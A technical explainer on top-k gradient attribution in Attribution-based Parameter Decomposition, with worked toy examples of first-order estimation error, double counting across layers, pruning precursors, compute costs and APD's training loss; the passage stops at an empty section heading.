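# Top-k gradient attribution for choosing which parameter components are active on an input

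## What does it mean for a parameter component to be active on an input?

Top-k gradient attribution is a rule for deciding which parts of its weights a trained neural network uses on a given input. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the algorithms inside trained networks. The rule scores each part with a first-order estimate of how much removing it would change the output, then keeps the k parts with the highest scores. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) on this rule in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The methods that followed APD kept most of its aims but dropped the rule.

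Judging the rule requires knowing what the scores are supposed to estimate, and "the network uses this part" has more than one reasonable meaning.

### Weights as a sum of components

A neural network's output depends on its input $x$ and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights are usually stored in matrices, one or more per layer, but we can list all their entries in a single parameter vector $\theta^*$ and write the output as $f(x, \theta^*)$. This vector has ten entries for the five-input toy network worked through below (leaving out its biases) and about 67 million for the language model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) decomposes.

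Parameter decomposition writes this vector as a sum:

$$\theta^* = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

Each $P_c$ is a parameter component with as many entries as $\theta^*$. It can therefore have nonzero entries in any layer, and one could run the network with $P_c$ as its complete set of weights. Ablating a component means subtracting all or part of it from the weights.

Researchers look for parameter components because neurons, attention heads and layers often don't correspond to individual computations. Braun and colleagues point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but it is needlessly long and each of its pieces does several unrelated things. Their alternative starts from the idea that a network should not need everything it has learned on every input. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. The relevant weights may be scattered over many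 neurons in several layers, but together they form one direction in the space of all weights. Moving the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, while setting the direction to zero should leave the output unchanged on inputs about something else. Someone who found such directions could study a few at a time instead of the whole network.

Plenty of sums add up to $\theta^*$, though, and most of them are worthless. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, make this point about a single weight matrix: it admits many decompositions, and the weights alone do not settle which one matches what the model does. APD therefore trains its components towards three properties:

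- **Faithfulness**: the components sum to the target network's weights.
- **Minimality**: as few components as possible suffice to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- **Simplicity**: each component involves as little machinery as possible, which in practice means few layers and matrices of low rank (matrices that act on only a few independent directions).

Without the simplicity requirement, the entire network would qualify as one component, active on every input. Faithfulness is needed to ensure that the components relate to the weights they are supposed to explain. Minimality is the hardest requirement to define because it depends on a definition of which components an input needs.

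The first test case in the APD paper is the toy model of superposition, a network small enough to work through by hand. It compresses five numbers into two and then expands them back to five. Its output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, where $W$ has two rows and five columns and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Most entries of a typical input are zero. Training often leaves the five columns of $W$ pointing at the corners of a regular pentagon. The natural components are then five rank-one matrices that sum to $W$, each holding one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere.

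Suppose the columns of $W$ have length 1, every output has a bias of −0.31, and the input is a 1 followed by zeros. The two hidden numbers are then the first column of $W$. Multiplying by $W^\top$ takes the dot product of that column with each of the five columns, which gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. After the bias and the ReLU, the output is 0.69 followed by four zeros. If we delete the other four columns, the dot products become 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the output stays the same. Only the first component is needed on this input.

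### Two definitions of "inactive"

The simplest way to generalise that little experiment is to remove all the supposedly inactive components together and look at the output. Let $s_c(x)$ be 1 for the components one keeps on input $x$ and 0 for the others, and build a new parameter vector from the kept ones:

$$\kappa(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} s_c(x)\, P_c$$

Under this weak definition, the discarded components are inactive if $f(x, \kappa(x)) \approx f(x, \theta^*)$ and far fewer than $C$ components are kept. Checking this takes one extra run of the network.

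Braun and colleagues give a counterexample that ruins it. Let $P_1$ to $P_{C-1}$ be expert networks, each good at one of the tasks the target network can do, and otherwise unrelated to it. Somebody could have trained them from scratch without ever looking inside the target. Then define the last component as whatever is missing:

$$P_C = \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C-1} P_c$$

By construction, the components now sum exactly to the target's weights. On each input, a single expert is enough to match the target's output. The decomposition passes the weak test with one active component per input, about as few as possible, but it contains no information about how the target network works.

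A network with two weights illustrates this trick. Let the output be $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, with target weights (2, 3). For the input (1, 0), the target gives 2, and so does an "expert" with weights (2, 7). For the input (0, 1), the target gives 3, and so does an expert with weights (−4, 3). The 7 and the −4 are arbitrary. A third component, (4, −7), makes the three sum to (2, 3) as required. Each expert alone gives the right answer on its own input, so the weak definition counts the other two components as inactive on that input.

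The strict definition closes this hole. Each component gets a dial $\gamma_c(x,t)$ that starts at 1 when $t = 0$ and arrives at $s_c(x)$ when $t = 1$, moving in one direction only. Kept components stay at 1 throughout, while the dials of the others slide down to 0. The requirement is that

$$f\Big(x, \sum_{c=1}^{C} \gamma_c(x,t)\, P_c\Big) \approx f(x, \theta^*)$$

at every point along every such path. Since the dials may fall in any order and at any pace, the paths between them pass through every combination of full and partial removals. With two inactive components, the weak definition checks one corner of a square of dial settings and the strict definition checks the whole square.

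The fake decomposition fails this test. On the input (1, 0), the output should be 2, but keeping the first expert and leaving the second one on gives 2 − 4 = −2. Leaving the leftover component on instead gives 6. The decomposition into (2, 0) and (0, 3) passes because it outputs 2 on this input however the second component is scaled. The pentagon also passes. Scaling the four unneeded columns by anything between 0 and 1 leaves their comparisons at 0.31 or below, and the bias and ReLU still turn those into zeros.

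The two definitions also differ on components that cancel. Suppose one component raises an output by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both can count as inactive under the weak definition. They are both active under the strict definition, because removing either one alone shifts the output by 5. The strict definition seems right here, since an account of the computation that left out two large opposing effects would mislead anyone who later edited one of the components.

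Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme version of the counterexample with one made-up component per training example, which makes the decomposition a lookup table of the training data. Their deeper reason for requiring the strict version is that explanations of single inputs should still hold when combined. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, a network built from both sets should behave correctly on both inputs. In the two-weight example, the two experts sum to weights of (−2, 10), which are wrong on both inputs. The same requirement rules out a subtler failure, in which many narrow copies, each tuned to a few inputs, replace one general mechanism. Switching the idle copies back on would make the mechanism's contribution too large and point it in the wrong direction.

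Taken literally, the strict definition may be too demanding. In a network that packs many circuits into few neurons, every idle circuit adds a little noise to the output. Suppose a thousand idle components each change an output by 0.01, up or down at random. These changes mostly cancel, for a total of around 0.3. But if an adversary removes only the components that push the output down, about five hundred that push it up remain, and the output moves by about 5. Some of those components would then have to count as active, though Bushnaq and colleagues would rather call them idle. They concede that such circuits are involved in the output to a small degree, and that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations someone studying or editing the model would realistically perform, so how close an approximation the "≈" in the definition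 requires is largely a judgment call.

Both definitions also assume what Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity, meaning that a network's mechanisms, if it has any, add together in weight space. They regard this as an empirical question for networks larger than toy models. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a 2025 report by Olah and colleagues disputes the assumption and names APD among the methods that share it. If the assumption fails for a network, no choice of components will satisfy the strict definition with only a few of them active, and a better attribution score would not help.

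### Needed for the output, or responding to the activations

So far "active" has meant that the network needs the component to produce its output. In practice, it also commonly means that the component responds strongly at its own layer, and the two can easily differ. Later methods work with subcomponents, each a rank-one piece $UV^\top$ of a single weight matrix. A subcomponent takes the dot product of the incoming activations $\varphi$ with $V$ and adds $U$, scaled by that product, to the matrix's output. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the strength of this response with the subcomponent's activation, defined as $\|U\|\, V^\top \varphi$. They distinguish it from causal importance, a learned number for how far a subcomponent resists ablation on an input.

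In the pentagon, one component responds strongly to an input but has no effect on the output. When the input has a 1 in first place, the third column produces −0.81 in the final multiplication, nearly as large in magnitude as the 1 from the column that matters, but the ReLU then sets it to zero. In a deeper network, other components can suppress a component's effect many layers later, which can't be detected by looking only at the component's own layer.

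If the dot product is zero, the piece contributes nothing at its layer, and removing it from an otherwise intact network cannot change the output. But a large dot product is only weak evidence that removing the piece would change the output. Networks that store more features than they have dimensions routinely produce overlaps, so Bushnaq and colleagues expect more interactions in general than causally important ones. In their language model, an average of 205 subcomponents are causally important at each token position, out of roughly 10,000 that remained in use after training.

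The appropriate sense of "active" depends on the question. Cao and colleagues train their components to reproduce the output of the weight matrix under study, which avoids sending the training signal through all the later layers. By that standard, the third column's −0.81 counts because it is part of what the matrix computes, regardless of its effect on later layers. APD's scores instead concern the network's final output, and in what follows "active" means needed for that output.

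### Why nobody can run the strict test directly

Suppose someone has a decomposition with $C$ components and wants to know which are active on one input. Any of the $2^C$ subsets could be the answer. Braun and colleagues trained 130 components for the second toy network in the APD paper, which gives about $10^{39}$ combinations of full removals, each needing its own run of the network. Components can also be partially removed, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) observe in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that the amount removed can take infinitely many values. The components also change at every step of training, so the answer for one input is out of date almost immediately.

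A faster procedure is to start from the complete network, remove one component at a time and record the change in output, called the component's ablation effect. This takes only $C$ runs and exposes the fake decomposition above. On the input (1, 0), removing the expert that supposedly produces the whole output changes the output by 2, while removing either the other expert or the leftover component changes it by 4. Keeping only the component ranked highest by ablation effect would therefore keep the wrong weights, and the mismatch in output would reveal the error.

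Removing one component at a time can also be misleading when two components are redundant. If either is enough on its own, removing just one has no effect, so both look inactive even though the network needs at least one of them. Even exact ablation effects therefore only approximate the strict definition.

They also still take a lot of compute, since they require $C$ runs per input at every training step. APD replaces them with gradient attributions, which estimate all the effects from derivatives evaluated at the complete network. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and trains the result to match the target's output. This comparison is the weak test again, which checks only one corner of the square, so keeping out components that merely imitate the network depends largely on the scores.

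## How is a component's gradient attribution calculated?

A gradient attribution measures how steeply the output slopes at the network's actual weights and extrapolates from that slope. Braun and colleagues give the score of component $P_c$ on input $x$ in their Equation 10:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} P_{c,n}\,\frac{\partial f_o}{\partial\theta_n}\Big)^2}$$

Here $f_o$ is output number $o$, $d$ is the number of outputs, and $n$ runs through all $N$ weights in the network. APD evaluates the derivatives at the input $x$ and the target network's weights $\theta^*$.

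The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The partial derivative is the rate at which output $o$ changes when one weight increases and the others stay put. Multiplying it by the component's entry for that weight, and adding up over all the weights, gives one number per output:

$$\delta_{c,o}(x) = \nabla_\theta f_o(x,\theta^*)\cdot P_c$$

This inner product is the rate at which output $o$ changes as the weights move in the direction of $P_c$. The rest of the formula combines the $d$ numbers by taking their root mean square. Squaring them keeps a +3 on one output from cancelling a −3 on another. Within a single $\delta_{c,o}$, though, two weights of the component cancel if one pushes the output up and the other pushes it down by the same amount. That is reasonable, because ablating the component removes both weights together.

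The two-weight network from the previous section has output $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ and weights (2, 3). The derivatives of the output with respect to the weights are the inputs, so on the input (1, 0) the gradient is (1, 0). Its inner products with the fake components (2, 7), (−4, 3) and (4, −7) are 2, −4 and 4. With only one output, each score is the absolute value of the inner product, so the scores are 2, 4 and 4. These exactly equal the ablation effects because the output is linear in the weights, so removing a component doesn't change the gradient. Most networks are not linear in their weights, so this agreement isn't guaranteed for them.

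### The Taylor expansion and what it leaves out

Ablating a component moves the weights from $\theta^*$ to $\theta^* - P_c$. If the output is smooth along the way, its Taylor expansion around $\theta^*$ is

$$f_o(x,\theta^*-P_c) = f_o(x,\theta^*) \;-\; \nabla_\theta f_o\cdot P_c \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_c^\top H_o\,P_c \;-\;\dots$$

where $H_o$ is the matrix of second derivatives of output $o$, with a row and a column for every weight. APD keeps the first-order term, so it estimates the change in output $o$ as $-\delta_{c,o}$. It drops the second-order term $\tfrac12 P_c^\top H_o P_c$ and everything after it.

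Ignoring the higher-order terms hardly matters when a component is small enough, because shrinking a component tenfold shrinks the first-order term tenfold and the second-order term a hundredfold. But the method doesn't force components to be small, and together they must add up to the whole network. The first-order estimate may therefore be inaccurate for a large component.

In the strict definition of "inactive", a dial $\gamma_c$ scales each component $c$. When all the dials are at 1, the derivative of output $o$ with respect to $\gamma_c$ is exactly $\delta_{c,o}$. Gradient attribution therefore measures the output's slope at the dial's full setting and assumes that the slope stays the same down to zero.

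### The idea comes from pruning

The idea is much older than parameter decomposition. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky used it to find the units that a trained network could do without. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly required a full pass through the training set for every unit, so they estimated it instead. They put an imaginary gate on each unit's output, took the derivative of the error with respect to the gate at its open setting of 1, and assumed that the slope stayed the same down to 0. In their simplest test, the network had four inputs and needed only one of them. That input's measured relevance was 5.36 and its estimated relevance was 0.46. Both figures were close to zero for the other three inputs, so the estimate still identified the right input despite being more than ten times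 too small.

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues applied the same expansion to image classifiers. They scored each feature map (the grid of activations that one filter produces) by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the training loss with respect to that activation. They wrote out the remainder but neglected it, mostly because calculating it takes a lot of computation, but also because ReLU activations tend to keep it small.

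That second reason is weaker for parameter components. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear in one layer's weights, so within each piece the second derivatives with respect to those weights are zero. But a component can hold weights in several layers, and the output depends on their product, so the second derivatives can be nonzero.

Optimal Brain Damage, an older pruning method, ignored the first-order term because training drives the average gradient of the loss towards zero. Molchanov and Tyree's team argued that the term still varies between examples, and that its typical absolute size is informative even when its average is zero. A near-zero average is less of a problem for APD because it differentiates the outputs themselves, and training does not push their gradients towards zero.

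The closest precursor to APD's formula is the "group contribution" of a set of weights, such as a convolutional filter. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov et al., 2019) defines it as the square of the summed products of each weight and its gradient. The term inside APD's average has the same form, with a component in place of the set of weights and an output in place of the loss. The paper also tests squaring each product before summing. If two weights contribute +5 and −5, the group contribution is 0, while squaring first gives 50. The group contribution correlated very poorly with true importance for large sets of weights, which the paper attributes to the average loss gradient vanishing. APD uses gradients of outputs on single inputs, so that explanation shouldn't apply to it.

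### Why APD scores outputs and not the divergence

During training, APD penalises the divergence between the target network's output and the output of the selected components. Using this divergence to score the components as well would be natural and would require only one backward pass, because it is a single number.

Let $D(\theta)$ be the divergence between the target's output $f(x,\theta^*)$ and the output with weights $\theta$. If attributions used the gradient of $D$ at $\theta=\theta^*$, every component would score zero. The two outputs are identical there, so $D$ is 0, which is its minimum because it can't be negative. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at a minimum, so the first-order estimate of any ablation's effect on $D$ is zero, however large the actual effect is.

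Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) ran into this problem in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* when they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of difference between two probability distributions, to score the connections between a language model's parts. They avoided it by using task-specific metrics, such as the difference between two of the model's output scores.

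A milder form of the problem appeared in a 1988 experiment by Mozer and Smolensky. They trained a network on sixteen cases, with one hidden unit handling a rule that covered fifteen of them and another handling the single exception. With squared error, the rule unit's relevance score was 0.029, slightly lower than the exception unit's 0.033. The network had learned the rule's cases best, so its error on them was nearly zero, and so was the gradient of the squared error. With absolute error, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17.

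APD's formula recovers what the gradient of the divergence misses. Suppose the divergence is the mean squared error between the two outputs. Ablating $P_c$ changes output $o$ by about $-\delta_{c,o}$, so the mean squared error it causes is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(f_o(x,\theta^*-P_c)-f_o(x,\theta^*)\big)^2 \;\approx\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\delta_{c,o}^2 \;=\; A_c(x)^2$$

The squared score is the leading-order estimate of the damage. Expanding $D$ itself to second order gives the same result. Its second-derivative matrix at $\theta^*$ is $\frac{2}{d}\sum_o \nabla f_o\,\nabla f_o^\top$, because the terms containing second derivatives of $f$ are multiplied by output differences that are zero there. So $\tfrac12 P_c^\top(\nabla^2 D)P_c$ is again $A_c^2$. This second-order estimate requires only first derivatives of the network. Pruning papers use a similar shortcut for the training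 loss. For example, *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) treats the gradient as roughly zero and replaces the second derivatives with products of gradients.

The match is with mean squared error specifically. A language model's raw outputs are logits, one score per word or word fragment in its vocabulary, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. A component that adds 1 to every logit gets an attribution of 1, yet removing it leaves every probability unchanged. An expansion of the KL divergence would correctly give this component 0. That expansion is $\tfrac12\sum_o p_o(\delta_{c,o}-\bar\delta_c)^2$, where $p_o$ is the probability of word $o$ and $\bar\delta_c$ is the average of the $\delta_{c,o}$ weighted by those probabilities. The networks in APD's experiments output plain numbers rather than logits, so the difference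 didn't come up. If the formula were applied unchanged to logits, it would also count large changes to the logits of words that have almost no probability.

Another option is to keep the divergence but take its gradient away from the minimum, where the gradient is zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a variant of attribution patching that averages the gradients of a KL divergence along a path between two inputs. These gradients need not be zero away from the unmodified run. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) use the divergence between the network's output on one input and a reference, which is its output on another, randomly chosen input. They also considered a uniform output and the average output as references, but judged the output on a random input to be the least biased choice. The resulting gradient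 is generally nonzero and can be computed with a single backward pass. It measures whether changing the weights in a given direction moves the output towards or away from that particular reference. A direction can affect the output without affecting this divergence, so Chrisman and colleagues average over many references to measure a direction's overall impact on the output for a given input.

### The rank-one case

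For a rank-one component that occupies a single matrix, the inner product splits into two factors. Let the matrix be $M$, the activations entering it $\varphi$, and the component $UV^\top$. Let $g_o$ be the gradient of output $o$ with respect to the matrix's output $M\varphi$. Backpropagation computes $g_o$ by working backward from the network's output.

Increasing the entry $M_{ij}$ by a small amount changes the $i$-th entry of $M\varphi$ by that amount times $\varphi_j$. The derivative of $f_o$ with respect to $M_{ij}$ is therefore $g_{o,i}\,\varphi_j$, and

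$$\delta_{c,o}=\sum_{i,j} g_{o,i}\,\varphi_j\,U_iV_j = (V\cdot\varphi)\,(U\cdot g_o)$$

The first factor is how strongly the incoming activations line up with the direction that the component reads from. The second is how sensitive the output is to the direction that it writes to. Only the second depends on $o$, so the score becomes

$$A_c(x)=|V\cdot\varphi|\;\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^d (U\cdot g_o)^2}$$

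The score combines the two senses of "active" from the previous section because it is the size of the local response, $\|U\|\,V^\top\varphi$, times the output's sensitivity along the unit vector in the direction of $U$. Braun and colleagues expect training on these scores to align the components' reading directions with the activations and their writing directions with the gradients. Directions with no activation or no downstream effect should drop out of the components.

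The product form also takes less arithmetic. A 768 by 3,072 matrix, the size found in the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, has about 2.4 million derivatives for each output, while the two dot products need only 3,840 multiplications. A component of higher rank, or with pieces in several matrices, is a sum of rank-one pieces, so its $\delta_{c,o}$ is the sum of their products. In a language model, each matrix acts on every token in the text, so when a component is ablated everywhere, each rank-one piece contributes one product per token position.

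This form makes a large body of existing evidence relevant. Removing $UV^\top$ only subtracts $U(V\cdot\varphi)$ from the matrix's output. Attribution patching, the method Syed and colleagues tested, estimates the effect of replacing an activation by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient. When that change is $-U(V\cdot\varphi)$, the two formulas are the same up to sign. APD's scores for a component confined to one matrix therefore have the same errors as attribution patching. These errors come only from the nonlinearity of the network downstream of the matrix, but components that span layers have an additional source of error.

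### Components that span layers count more than once

The network $y = v\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(w x)$ has one hidden neuron. With $w=2$, $v=3$ and $x=1$, its output is 6. If a single component holds both weights, removing it sets the output to 0, so the ablation effect is 6.

The derivative of $y$ with respect to $w$ is $vx=3$, and multiplying by $w$ gives 6. The derivative with respect to $v$ is $wx=2$, and multiplying by $v$ also gives 6. The score is the sum of these two products, 12, which is twice the true effect.

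Each of the two terms is correct for its own weight, since setting either $w$ or $v$ to zero would lower the output by 6. But setting both to zero also lowers it by only 6, because the output is already zero once either weight is. If both weights are scaled by $\gamma$, the output is $6\gamma^2$, and its slope at $\gamma=1$ is 12. The second-order term that APD drops would remove exactly the extra 6. The error comes only from multiplying two weights in the same component, not from a ReLU switching off or from saturation.

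The general version follows from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. Consider a ReLU network without biases, in which the signal passes through $L$ weight matrices in a row. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number $a$ multiplies the signal by $a$ at each matrix, so $f_o(x,a\theta)=a^L f_o(x,\theta)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ and setting $a=1$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta f_o\cdot\theta = L\,f_o$$

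If the components sum to the target's weights, their inner products sum to the left-hand side:

$$\sum_{c=1}^C \delta_{c,o} = L\,f_o(x,\theta^*)$$

Removing every component would change the output by $f_o$, since a bias-free network with zero weights outputs zero. The estimates add up to $L f_o$. If one component spans every layer and produces the whole output on some input, its score is $L$ times the effect of ablating it.

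Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, proved a more detailed result that shows where the excess comes from. It covers scores of the form gradient times weight, which include Mozer and Smolensky's. In networks with ReLU-like activations and no biases, the scores in each layer sum to the same total, which for a single output is the output itself. The scores across $L$ layers therefore sum to $L$ times the output. In networks with biases, the output equals the sum of the scores for one layer's weights and the corresponding terms for the biases in that layer and all later ones.

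If every component spans the same number of layers, the overcounting multiplies all the scores by roughly the same factor and doesn't change their order. It can change the order when some components span more layers than others. For example, we could add a second neuron whose incoming weight of 8 and outgoing weight of 1 are in separate components. On $x=1$, removing either of these components changes the output by 8, and each scores 8. Removing the first neuron's component changes the output by only 6, but that component scores 12, so top-k selection with $k=1$ would keep the component whose removal does the least damage. This could easily happen in a decomposition that has not finished training, with some mechanisms joined across layers and others still split between components.

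The factor of $L$ depends on the architecture. In a network with skip connections, which carry activations past some layers, different paths pass through different numbers of matrices. The scaling argument doesn't hold for networks with softmax attention, normalisation layers or smooth activation functions. But the underlying cause is still present wherever one component contains weights that the network multiplies together.

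### Scoring the pentagon

This example calculates gradient attributions for the pentagon network from the previous section, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$. As before, component $c$ holds column $c$ of $W$, and the input is a 1 followed by zeros. The bias is now −0.35 instead of −0.31, to keep the neighbouring outputs away from the ReLU's threshold.

Before the ReLU, the first output is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The second and fifth are 0.31 − 0.35 = −0.04, and the third and fourth are −0.81 − 0.35 = −1.16. The network therefore outputs 0.65 and four zeros. The ReLU is flat below zero, so the last four outputs have zero derivative with respect to every weight, and only the first output can contribute to a score.

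With this input, the first output before the ReLU is $w_1\cdot w_1 - 0.35$, where $w_1$ is the first column of $W$. Its gradient is $2w_1$ with respect to $w_1$ and zero with respect to the other columns. The inner product of this gradient with component 1 is $2\,w_1\cdot w_1 = 2$, so component 1's score is $\sqrt{2^2/5}=0.894$. The other four components score 0.

We can measure the true effects by removing the columns one at a time. Without the first column, the hidden activations are both zero, all five outputs become $\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.35)=0$, and the first output drops by 0.65. The root-mean-square change is $\sqrt{0.65^2/5}=0.291$. Removing any of the other columns changes nothing.

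| Component | Gradient attribution | Actual effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.291 |
| 2 to 5 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking is right, but the size is about three times too large. $W$ appears twice in the formula for the network, once to compress the input and once to expand it, so the estimate counts component 1 twice, which doubles the estimated change from 1 to 2. As the component shrinks, the quantity before the ReLU falls by 1, from 0.65 to −0.35, but the output stops at zero and so falls by only 0.65. The output reaches zero when the dial is at 0.59, but the linear estimate keeps decreasing as the dial is turned down further.

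Tanaka and colleagues' rule for biases also holds here. Each use of $W$ contributes 1 and the bias contributes −0.35, and 1 − 0.35 equals the output of 0.65. APD treats the biases as one extra, always-active component and does not score them.

The overestimate doesn't matter when choosing one component on this input. But it affects any procedure that compares scores between inputs, because the factor by which the score is too large changes with the input. When the first input is 0.5 instead of 1, the score halves to 0.447 but the true effect falls to 0.067, so the score goes from about three times the true effect to nearly seven times.

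Experiments on larger networks also show that gradient estimates rank components more accurately than they predict the size of each component's effect. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues found a rank correlation above 93% between their estimates and a reliable measure of true importance on networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) tested first-order estimates on a model of atomic structures. The estimates became less accurate as more of the model was removed, but they remained strongly correlated with the actual changes. Recalculating the scores after each small round of pruning made the estimates more accurate at high pruning ratios, but the pruned models deviated from the original about as much as before, so the added accuracy had not noticeably improved the choice of what to remove.

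Syed and colleagues found that, on a small language model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects ($R^2=0.27$) and were about twice as large on average. The overestimate came from curvature in the model's response, not from double counting across layers, since each score concerned a single connection. Even so, averaged over three tasks, keeping the highest-scoring connections recovered the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand better than existing automated methods did. It is encouraging that crude scores can make good selections, though Syed and colleagues point out that circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard.

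### Which weights the gradients come from

The formula takes its derivatives at $\theta^*$, the target network's weights, which stay fixed while the components change during training. This is useful early on, when the sum of the components is not yet close to $\theta^*$ and a gradient taken at that sum would describe a different network.

Braun and colleagues made one exception, for the toy model with five features and two hidden dimensions, the same shape as the pentagon above. There they had to take the attributions from the network formed by the components instead of the target network. They describe training in this setting as very brittle and suspect that heavy interference between five features in two dimensions is the cause. The change did not help in their other experiments. Once the components sum to the target's weights, both networks give identical gradients, so the exception affects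 how training reaches a solution but not what the final scores mean.

### What the calculation costs

Backpropagation calculates the derivatives of one number with respect to all the weights in a single backward pass. The formula uses the derivatives of each output, so it takes one forward pass and $d$ backward passes per input, or five backward passes for the pentagon. The language model of Bushnaq and colleagues has a vocabulary of 50,277, so scoring components by their effect on its prediction at one position would take 50,277 backward passes, or about 26 million over a full context of 512 positions.

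Forward-mode differentiation pushes a direction in weight space through the network alongside the activations. One pass along $P_c$ gives $\delta_{c,o}$ for all the outputs, so each component needs its own pass. Exact ablation also takes one run per component, so forward mode takes as many runs as ablation but gives only an approximation.

Backward passes are only a bargain, then, if the network has far fewer outputs than components. In APD's main experiments it did not:

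| Network | Outputs (backward passes) | Components (forward-mode passes or exact ablations) |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition model, 40 features | 40 | 50 |
| Compressed computation, one layer | 100 | 130 |
| Compressed computation, two layers | 100 | 200 |
| Language model of Bushnaq and colleagues | 50,277 | 38,912 subcomponents |

A backward pass usually takes more compute than a forward pass, so in the first three cases the gradient scores saved little or no compute over removing the components one by one. The last row is hypothetical because nobody used this rule on that model, but the approximation would have taken more passes than the exact measurement.

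Braun and colleagues mention in a footnote that a random-probe technique they know from lattice physics might reduce the computation to one backward pass. The method gives each output a random sign $r_o$, either +1 or −1, and backpropagates the single number $\sum_o r_o f_o$. Multiplying the resulting gradient into the component gives $\sum_o r_o\delta_{c,o}$. The square of this sum contains every $\delta_{c,o}^2$ plus cross terms such as $2r_1r_2\,\delta_{c,1}\delta_{c,2}$, which average out to zero over random signs. Dividing the square by $d$ therefore gives an unbiased estimate of $A_c^2$.

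Suppose a component changes two outputs by 3 and −3. If the probe's two signs agree, it gives 0, and if they differ, it gives 36. The average is 18, which is the correct sum of squares, but any single probe is off by 18. In the pentagon only one output changes, so one probe gives the exact score. In the worst case, the relative error of the squared score after $n$ probes is about $\sqrt{2/n}$, so reducing it to 10% takes 200 probes, which is still far fewer than 50,277.

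Researchers in other areas already use random projections to estimate derivatives. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) penalizes the overall size of a classifier's derivatives at every training step. Calculating that size exactly takes computation proportional to the number of outputs, but on a small digit classifier, one or three random projections gave practically the same accuracy as the exact method. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses the same estimator with normally distributed probes, and *Importance Estimation with Random Gradient for Neural Network Pruning* (2023) shows that first-order pruning scores can also be calculated from random gradients. A training penalty tolerates noise because errors average out over thousands of steps. APD, however, selects components separately for each input, so a noisy probe could swap two components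 near the cut-off.

APD's memory use also grows with the number of components, because each one can be as large as the entire target network. Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of APD's developers went on to work, later described the method as too computationally demanding to scale.

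## How does top-k selection turn scores into a set of active components?

Gradient attributions rank the components on an input, and APD treats the top k as active. The researcher chooses k before training because the ranking has no natural cut-off between active and inactive components. APD makes this selection at every training step, so k also determines which components training changes on which inputs, and therefore what the components become.

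### One training step

Braun and colleagues start from random components and repeat these steps on one batch of inputs after another:

1. Run the target network on each input and record the output.
2. Backpropagate from each output to the weights, and calculate every component's score $A_c(x)$ on every input.
3. Set $s_c(x)$ to 1 for the highest-scoring components and to 0 for the rest.
4. Add up the kept components to get $\kappa(x)$, and run the network with $\kappa(x)$ as its weights. This is the sparse forward pass.
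5. Calculate a loss with three terms, and move the components a small step in the direction that lowers it.

The loss for one input is

$$\Big\|\theta^*-\sum_{c}P_c\Big\|^2 \;+\; \beta\,D\big(f(x,\theta^*),f(x,\kappa(x))\big)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{c}s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}\lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p}$$

The faithfulness term is the squared distance between the target's weights and the sum of all the components. It doesn't depend on the input.

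The minimality term measures how far the output of the sparse forward pass is from the target's output, using mean squared error in APD's experiments. Minimizing it trains a small set of components to reproduce that output. Despite its name, the term doesn't count components, because k already fixes their number.

The simplicity term applies only to the kept components. $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$-th singular value of component $c$'s matrix in layer $l$. A matrix's rank is its number of nonzero singular values, and raising these values to a power $p$ below 1 penalises several moderate values more than one large one. With $p=0.9$, the penalty is 2 for two singular values of 1 but 1.37 for a single value of 1.41, although the two matrices have the same overall size. Calculating singular values for every matrix at every step would be slow, so Braun and colleagues store each matrix as a sum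 of rank-one pieces and penalise the sizes of the pieces instead.

For the networks that compute more functions than they have neurons, Braun and colleagues added another term comparing the activations after the ReLUs in the two forward passes. Without it, the kept components might produce the right output by a different computation, especially since the scores used to pick them are imperfect. But matching every hidden activation would be too strict, because inactive components are expected to add noise that the ReLUs later filter out. They call the right balance an open problem.

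In step 3, $s_c(x)$ is either 0 or 1, and a small change to a component almost never changes this value, so no gradient flows through the choice during training. On a given input, the minimality and simplicity terms change only the kept components. Only the faithfulness term changes a rejected component, and its gradient is the same for every component because the term depends only on their sum.

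### How selection feeds back into the scores

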